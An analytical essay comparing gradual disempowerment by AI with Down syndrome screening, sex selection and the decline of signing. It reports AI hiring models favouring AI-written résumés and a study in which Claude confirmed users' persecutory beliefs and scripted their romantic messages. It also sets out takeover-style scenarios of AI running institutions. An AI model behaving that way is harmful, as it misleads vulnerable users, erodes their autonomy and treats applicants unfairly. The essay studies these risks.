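An employer can also reduce the bias with simple changes. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance, or combined a large model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures reduced the preference for AI text over human text by between 17% and 63%. Whoever sets up the software therefore partly decides how large the bias is.

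### What students choose to study

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will make worthless. Someone deciding on a degree, for example, may avoid a field where employers are choosing AI over people. Computer science enrollment is the obvious place to check for this.

In fall 2026, computer and information science enrolment fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment barely changed. The Clearinghouse had also reported falls of between 3.6% and 14.0% in fall 2025, depending on the type of institution and degree. The 2026 figures are preliminary, and the Clearinghouse does not say what caused the fall.

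The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) attributes this year's changes in higher education enrolment to the cost of study, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about AI in technology careers. Cost and loan limits cannot explain much of the fall in computing enrolment. The loan limits do not apply to undergraduates, and students in programmes that grew also face rising costs. Two-year colleges gained students overall while their computing programmes shrank by an eighth, and undergraduate health programmes at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%.

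The cause of the decline in students is therefore mostly specific to computing, but it is not necessarily AI. Colleges had expanded their departments during a long boom, and MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes the present fall as the bust that followed. Some students have only switched to data science and data analytics, and still expect to make a living from computers. Enrollment in those degrees is growing quickly and had reached nearly 80,000 by fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse.

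Even when students avoid a field because of AI, they may be reacting to the current job market rather than to a forecast. A student who hears that last year's graduates cannot find work has good reason to choose another field, whether or not AI keeps improving. Researchers could test whether expectations have a separate effect by looking at fields where people predict that AI will take over but firms still hire beginners at the usual rate. If enrolment fell there too, that would be much stronger evidence that students are acting on predictions about AI.

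### Advice and private life

People also turn to AI for advice they might once have sought from a friend, a doctor or a priest. *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how this can go wrong, used privacy-protecting software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for three kinds of harm. A conversation might give someone false beliefs about the world, give them moral judgements that are not really their own, or lead them to act in ways that do not fit their values. Because the researchers usually could not see what the person did after the conversation, they rated the potential for harm rather than the harm itself.

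The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis. Risks of harm were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

Still, in some striking cases, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In long exchanges about romance, it wrote every message for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending it. A few users came back to say they regretted it, and the researchers quote the phrase "it wasn't me".

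Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of harm nevertheless got a higher share of approving ratings than average. The share of rated conversations with such a risk also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in the model, in who leaves ratings, or in how much users trusted AI.

The ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. If users rate an assistant highly when it tells them what to do, training on those ratings could make it do so more often. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people would prefer, with the aim of making assistants helpful, honest and harmless. The model sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer.

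High ratings do not prove that people want to give up control. Someone in distress may be grateful for clear instructions but reject them a week later. Others may really prefer to defer, and the study does not treat this as a harm. Its definition of disempowerment excludes people who let AI choose a restaurant or who can no longer navigate without a phone.

For the same reason, the study does not measure how often people choose AI over people. Someone who stops calling their sister and talks to Claude every evening would not be counted if the conversations were truthful and fit their values. The sister would lose a role, and if millions of people did the same, many friends and advisers would too. To measure this, researchers would have to follow people over time and ask whom they used to turn to.

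### Lost roles and bargaining power

Most of these measurements concern people's roles rather than their legal or political standing. A young person who does not get a job in accounting still has a vote and the protection of employment law. However, the way firms cut junior jobs may make both harder to use. An applicant who suspects that a biased model rejected her can at least identify a decision to challenge, but if the firm never advertised the job, nobody knows who would have got it.

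Pay is the closest measure of workers' standing in the payroll data. If workers exposed to AI were losing bargaining power, we would expect employers to offer them less pay as well as hire fewer of them. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found a change in employment but not in base pay. This is mild evidence against a loss of bargaining power, although the figures leave out bonuses and shares, and a firm may find it easier to stop hiring than to lower its pay offers.

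A better test would compare occupations where AI mostly replaces workers to occupations where it mostly helps them. Researchers could track pay settlements, strike outcomes, and how often employers give way to complaints about the software that ranks applicants. If workers began losing these disputes first in the occupations where AI mostly replaces them, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people have influence because institutions need their work.

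## Where the screening model fits the AI case and where it fails

Danish couples and American employers have each made thousands of separate decisions that left a group with fewer members or less work than it would otherwise have had. In Denmark, about three in four expected births of children with Down syndrome did not take place in 2006. In the United States, young people in the occupations most exposed to AI hold 19% fewer jobs than they would if their employment had kept pace with that of other young workers, and AI is probably part of the reason. The table compares all five cases on the same six questions.

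| | Down syndrome screening | Embryo selection | Sex selection in South Korea | Implants and signing | Replacement by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Parents, nearly all outside the group | Parents, guided by a company's ranking | Parents, including mothers, who belong to the group | Mostly hearing parents | Managers, officials and users, all human |
| What does each choice remove? | A pregnancy | An embryo's chance of transfer | A pregnancy | A child's likely use of sign language | A job, a task or a part in someone's life |
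| Was there an upstream decision? | National offers, cut-offs and funding | Companies' choice of traits and weights; British law | A campaign for small families; lax enforcement of abortion law | Free implants, ordinary schooling, little help with signing | AI companies' products; public funding, taxes and regulation |
| Does each loss make the next likelier? | Little sign of it | Possibly, through competition and blame | No clear sign | Yes, because a language needs users | Predicted but not shown |
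| What happens to those who remain? | Longer lives and more rights, but insecure support | Too early to tell | Women gained rights, mostly for other reasons | More recognition, fewer places to sign | Fewer openings for the young; base pay unchanged so far |
| What has slowed or reversed it? | Later motherhood; lower uptake where tests are not routine | Cost and weak predictions; a ban in Britain | Parents no longer needed a son | Perhaps late learners and bilingual classes | AI's mistakes; a few strikes and rules |

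### What the cases share

In every column, a reasonable person could defend most of the individual choices and still dislike the result. Bryant, who has studied prenatal testing for over 20 years, writes that she fully respects individual women's decisions but finds the shrinking population of people like her brother "more personally difficult". Similarly, one can easily defend a manager who lets software prepare the monthly accounts and still worry about the combined effect of thousands of managers doing the same.

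The defences rest on different grounds, though. A couple's decision concerns their own family and the woman's body, and people who support a right to abortion think the state may not overrule it. Hardly anyone thinks an employer has a comparable right to replace staff, and governments already regulate how and why firms can dismiss people. Someone who concluded from screening that private choices are beyond regulation would therefore give up too early on regulating the replacement of workers with AI.

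Parents and managers both choose under pressure. Bryant calls it "disingenuous" to assume that a choice always shows autonomy, when it may also show that a society fails to include people with intellectual disabilities. The pressure on managers is harsher in one respect, because competition can remove the firms that choose differently. A firm that keeps its staff while its rivals cut costs may go out of business, whereas the few Danish couples who continue the pregnancy each year still become parents.

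People affected by such a pattern often look for someone who planned it. Scientific American's *Unnatural selection* (2011) reports that 37 parents and supporters in New Zealand complained to the International Criminal Court in July 2011 about their country's screening programme, accusing the state, and the Minister of Health in particular, of crimes against humanity. Stephens (2017), an American actor and campaigner with Down syndrome, told a committee of the US Congress that officials in Iceland, Denmark and South Korea had promised to make their countries "Down syndrome free by 2030". The Danish record contains no such target, but the campaigners were right that governments had made decisions too, since governments designed and funded the tests that parents accepted.

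A government's reason for offering a test affects what it is responsible for. The Hastings Center's *Is Noninvasive Prenatal Genetic Testing Eugenic?* discusses two reasons the bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky gave for offering the newer blood test widely: women's reproductive autonomy and public health. An official who cares only about autonomy can be indifferent to how many children with Down syndrome are born. A company that sells bookkeeping software can't be as indifferent to its product's effects, because even if it doesn't want people to lose influence over society, it wants the product to do work that bookkeepers are paid for.

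Calling the choices "uncoordinated" therefore leaves out at least as much in the AI case as it does in screening. Jedlička describes AI research as the business of a few large companies backed by banks, universities and government agencies. He traces the American industry to public research spending and tax relief. He also borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People who want to use an invention can pay others to develop it, as governments do when they fund AI for military use.

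A government can change its screening programme regardless of what its neighbours do, as Denmark did, but a government that restricts AI has to consider foreign firms and armies that don't face the same restriction.

### A steady reduction and an accelerating loss

Down syndrome usually arises by chance at conception, in families with no history of it. Having fewer people with the condition today does not reduce the number of affected pregnancies next year. At Denmark's 2006 reduction rate of 76%, the number of births for every 100 expected is

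100 × (1 − 0.76) = 24

and it will be 24 again the next year, and in twenty years' time, as long as testing and parents' decisions stay the same. It would be a mistake to apply the 76% to the remaining 24 and expect only six births in the second year. Births fall to a lower level and stay there.

Human roles could behave differently, because nothing automatically replaces a role that people have lost. Suppose that the share of remaining roles lost in each period is 2% plus a fifth of the share already lost. The extra fifth stands for feedback. A firm that has automated one department has the software and experience to automate another, and workers who have lost ground are less able to object. If *H* is the share of roles that people still hold, then

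next *H* = *H* × [1 − 0.02 − 0.2 × (1 − *H*)]

People lose 2% of their roles in the first period and 2.4% of the remainder in the second. By the twelfth period the rate is 11%.

| Period | Births per 100 expected, with screening | Human roles left, losing 2% per period | Human roles left, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 24 | 92% | 90% |
| 8 | 24 | 85% | 72% |
| 12 | 24 | 78% | 49% |
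| 16 | 24 | 72% | 27% |
| 20 | 24 | 67% | 12% |

People's share of their original roles falls below half in period 12 with feedback and in period 35 without it. The numbers are invented, and a period could be a year or a decade, but the table shows why feedback would be hard to detect early. After four periods, the two paths differ by about two percentage points, too little to tell them apart in real data. The employment gap for young Americans in exposed occupations grew from 15% to 19% in less than a year, and either path could produce a rise like that.

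Screening for Down syndrome resembles the steady model. In most of the UK, the termination rate stayed near 90% while attitudes to people with the condition improved, which does not fit the feedback implied by the loss-of-support argument. Embryo selection is also mostly steady, since each couple starts with its own embryos whatever other couples have chosen. Competition for university places could lead more couples to select embryos, but only up to the total number of couples. In South Korea, the shortage of girls among births in 1990 did not make the next year's fetuses more likely to be male.

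Of the four older cases, the signing Deaf community is the best guide to how gradual disempowerment is supposed to work, although Down syndrome has much better birth records. It comes closest to the accelerating model, because each child who does not learn to sign makes the language a little less useful to the next. It still differs from the AI case, because deaf children are born every year and could learn to sign if their parents and schools wanted them to.

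### Choosers who belong to the losing group

If people with Down syndrome lose classmates or services because fewer of them are born, most parents who ended a pregnancy will not feel the loss. But a manager who automates junior accounting may have a daughter who wants to be an accountant. This gives managers a reason to stop, which most prospective parents do not have.

Researchers could adapt the test that Alfred Kahn proposed for the Ithaca railway. They could ask people how much they would pay each year to keep humans in particular roles, such as teaching or judging, and compare the answers with what automation saves. If people would pay more than automation saves, their separate choices would be producing a result they reject.

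But belonging to a group is weak protection if its members do not gain and lose together. Korean mothers selected against girls though they were female themselves. An owner who profits from automation and a graduate who cannot find a first job are both human, but this may matter little to either of them. Jedlička expects people to divide along these lines. Those whose income depends on AI companies could become "AI-loyalists" who defend the technology, while people who have lost work or autonomy could organise against them.

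A person with Down syndrome can object to screening as a judgement by people who do not share the condition. Humans can hardly make the same objection when an employer chooses AI to do the accounts, because the employer is human too.

### People who are never born and people who already exist

Screening affects who is born, while AI displaces people who already exist. Screening therefore raises the non-identity problem, which concerns choices that determine which people will exist. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins from an intuition described by Derek Parfit that something can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Suppose a couple avoid having a child with Down syndrome and later have another child. The later child has no complaint, because they would not exist if the couple had chosen differently. The child the couple avoided having never had a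 life that could go well or badly.

The same reasoning applies to parents who decline screening and have a child with Down syndrome. They have not made the child worse off, since this child could not have been born without the condition. Yet many people feel that it can be wrong to create a life with serious avoidable hardship, even if the life is worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this view is inconsistent with holding both that a wrong must make things worse for someone and that a life worth living does not make things worse for the person who has it.

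This account assumes that no one with a claim to life exists before birth. People who believe a fetus already has such a claim will say that a termination harms a particular individual. For them, the problem does not arise with terminations, though it still does when a couple postpones conception and has a different child.

*Genetic Testing and Abortion* (2007), a post on an American law blog, removes abortion from the question with a thought experiment about a therapy that switches off the extra chromosome in the womb. A woman who accepted it would have the same child, without Down syndrome. If every woman accepted it, the number of people with the condition would fall further than it has in Denmark, but the same children would still be born. We therefore cannot tell from a falling number whether anyone has lost anything.

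A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI raises no such puzzle, because she already exists and we can compare her life with the one she would otherwise have had. Even if fewer births of children with Down syndrome harm nobody, it does not follow that displacing workers harms nobody.

The puzzle returns if disempowerment lasts for generations. Large changes in an economy affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century almost no one alive would have existed without those changes. Philosophers usually make this point about environmental policy, but it applies equally to AI. Someone born in 2130 into a comfortable society where humans decide nothing could not say our choices had made their life worse. To call that outcome bad for later generations, we would need a principle that compares how good different people's lives are, rather than one that requires someone to have been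 made worse off.

### Selecting against a trait and selecting for output

Parents who act on a diagnosis of Down syndrome are avoiding the condition, regardless of what the child might later achieve. A firm choosing between a person and AI to do its accounts, however, has good reason to keep the person if they do the work better or more cheaply.

Firms select for output, so workers can respond in a way a fetus cannot, at least until AI improves faster than they can retrain. Selecting for output also protects roles in which customers want a human. But while screening for Down syndrome selects only against fetuses with the condition, a firm looking for cheaper work may consider AI for any role. The hiring software that favours AI-written résumés falls between these two cases, since it selects for a style of writing.

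South Korean parents were also selecting partly for what a child would do. Sons lost their favoured place partly because pensions and savings had begun to provide the old-age support that sons had provided. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar loss, on a larger scale, for people in general. But South Korean men kept their votes, property and jobs, and parents still loved the sons they had. Losing one kind of usefulness is much less dangerous for a group that keeps many others.

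### Rights without economic power

The argument about gradual disempowerment depends on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* makes an extreme version of this claim, that governments will have no incentive to look after citizens whose work they no longer tax. People with Down syndrome are the strongest counterexample to that version. They have never had much economic power, yet since 1950 they have gained rights to schooling, protection from discrimination and decades of life expectancy.

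The obvious reply is that other humans won or granted these gains. In 1985 the US Supreme Court considered whether Cleburne, Texas, could refuse a permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The National Down Syndrome Congress supported the Association for Retarded Citizens' *Motion and Brief Amici Curiae* (1985), a submission from outside groups. Volunteer parents had led the Association for Retarded Citizens, which had 1,360 local chapters, since 1950. These parents could vote, pay taxes and hire lawyers. The court ruled against the city but declined to give people with intellectual disabilities the special protection it gives racial minorities.

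On this view, people with Down syndrome had standing because they mattered to people with power. Beaudry's *Disability and Contractual Expectations* finds a similar weakness in social contract theories, which base justice on an agreement among people. It argues that these theories either fail to give people with severe intellectual disabilities a robust moral status or make that status "merely derivative or contingent". If AI replaced nearly all human workers, the rest of humanity would have few working relatives to speak for them.

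This reply is persuasive about how the gains came about, but it is incomplete. Several People First organisations, in which people with intellectual disabilities speak for themselves, signed the Cleburne brief. Most of the legislators and judges who agreed with the parents did not have a disabled child, so some must have been convinced that the parents were right. People can be convinced of this without needing anything from those they help.

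The counterexample refutes the claim that institutions always abandon people they do not need, but it does not show that people would be safe if nobody with power cared about them. If human owners or officials still controlled AI, others could try to persuade them, as parents persuaded Congress. If AI systems ran institutions with no human in control, people's safety would depend on whether those systems valued them for their own sake. We can learn little about that from the disability record, because humans ran every institution in it.

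The two groups also differ in size. About 220,000 Americans had Down syndrome in 2018, or roughly one in 1,500. Taxpayers can support a group of that size at little cost to each. Supporting almost everyone would be a far larger commitment, even if AI had made the economy much richer.

These rights also have not entirely freed disabled people from having to be useful. A parent writes in TIME that officials set the share of care costs for Millie, a severely disabled 24-year-old who does not speak, at the equivalent of a $21,000 annual deductible. She would be exempt if she joined a programme for disabled people who work, so her parent had to find her a job. A later government can also take such rights away. Scientific American's *Making America Ableist Again*, an opinion piece, accuses the Trump administration of targeting services and protections that disabled Americans rely on.

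Stephens seems to have understood this when he asked Congress to fund research on Down syndrome. He said he should not have to justify his existence, but he still offered reasons to value people like him, evidently expecting usefulness to count. He argued that their extra chromosome could help scientists understand Alzheimer's disease and that they make their families happier. Congress supported a research programme, which began the following year, though nobody can say which argument persuaded its members.

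The experience of other groups without paid work suggests that people can be comfortable without having control over their lives. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on retirees, lottery winners, citizens of Gulf states and financially dependent spouses, among others. Retirees are generally satisfied with life if they chose to stop working. Dependent spouses can also do well, but their dependence can make it harder to leave an unhappy relationship, and they are vulnerable if the support ends. Chan and colleagues think a basic income would be valuable but far from sufficient, because people also need lasting control over their lives.

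Monarchs are a more extreme example. David Duvenaud told Wiblin that kings who nominally owned everything became figureheads with little room to act. He thinks a small group of "legacy humans" could likewise own a vast machine economy without running it, and that everyone else might eventually stop respecting their property rights. He adds that keeping humans alive would be cheap and that this outcome is not inevitable.

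In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' work, Matthew Barnett points out that aristocrats lost influence because of the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. He asks whether a peaceful loss of human power could be good too. But the people who gained the aristocrats' influence were human and far outnumbered them. Anyone who uses this precedent to welcome human disempowerment has to argue that AI systems would also deserve the influence they gained.

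### What the Korean reversal shows about correction

South Korea's sex ratio at birth returned to normal mainly because parents had less reason to prefer sons, not because of the ban on sex screening. By the same logic, taxes that made AI more expensive relative to human labour might do more than a ban that firms could evade. But South Korea was partly lucky, because it introduced pensions for other reasons and they happened to weaken the preference for sons.

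The reversal was also unusually easy. Each pregnancy had a nearly even chance of producing a girl, whatever earlier couples had chosen, so the sex ratio at birth returned to normal as soon as couples stopped selecting. A country that wanted human accountants back after twenty years of automation would first have to train them, and it might have no one left to teach them. The reason for wanting a son also grew weaker, whereas the reason for choosing AI may grow stronger as AI gets cheaper.

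Most importantly, sex selection did not reduce parents' power to choose differently. The accelerating model can show why this matters if we add the correcting feedback that Jedlička finds missing. In this version, people also win back a tenth of their lost roles each period, through new kinds of work, strikes or laws. If they can do this no matter how few roles they have left, the decline stops with people holding about 43% of their original roles.

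If people's power to win roles back shrinks in proportion to the roles they still hold, as it would if their influence came from being needed, the same effort no longer stops the decline, and their share falls towards zero. If they initially win back three-tenths instead of one-tenth, the decline stops early in both cases, at 86% if their power stays constant and at 80% if it shrinks.

Kulveit and colleagues could be right even if people resist. South Korean parents kept all of their power to correct the pattern, so their success is poor evidence about workers who might lose that power.

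### Objections to making the comparison

Writers have discussed disability, selection and AI together, but none appears to have compared screening in detail with the replacement of people by AI. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) comes close in subject. It warns that software for choosing embryos might select against any trait that makes implantation less likely, which could extend the expressivist objection well beyond disability. It recommends monitoring for such effects and giving everyone the resources for a good life. But the AI in that paper helps people choose embryos and does not replace anyone.

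Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, connects AI with bioethics. According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope applies Catholic social teaching to AI and criticises transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human biological limits, as a threat to human dignity. This offers a moral reason to worry about both genetic selection and AI, but whether many private choices add up in the same way in both is a separate question.

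Some people will object that the comparison uses disabled people as a warning to everyone else. Stephens called people with Down syndrome "the canary in the eugenics coal mine", but he was speaking about his own group and about further genetic selection, and he wanted Congress to help that group. A writer who mentions people with Down syndrome only to alarm others about AI asks for nothing on their behalf. Common Dreams' *Everybody Loves Frank* (2018), whose full title adds "When it's Convenient", makes a similar complaint about the politicians who applauded Stephens.

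The argument compares how separate choices add up in the two cases. It doesn't require people with Down syndrome to resemble workers replaced by AI in any other way. The comparison becomes insulting if it suggests that AI will make the rest of us like people with Down syndrome, slower than those around us and dependent on them. That would treat being like Stephens as the thing to fear, and he told Congress that he has a great life.

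Parents also have grounds to object. A couple deciding what to do after a diagnosis may not want to be compared to a company cutting its wage bill. The comparison can also suggest that ending a pregnancy is like dismissing a worker, which assumes an answer to what a fetus is owed. But Bryant, who supports women's right to decide, warns that its defenders must not justify it "at the expense of the humanity and value of people with Down syndrome".

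Relying on the other cases would avoid much of this. The signing Deaf community is a better example of feedback, and South Korea is a better example of reversal. The case of people with Down syndrome adds evidence that a group can gain rights and longer lives without economic power, which makes the forecast about AI less frightening.
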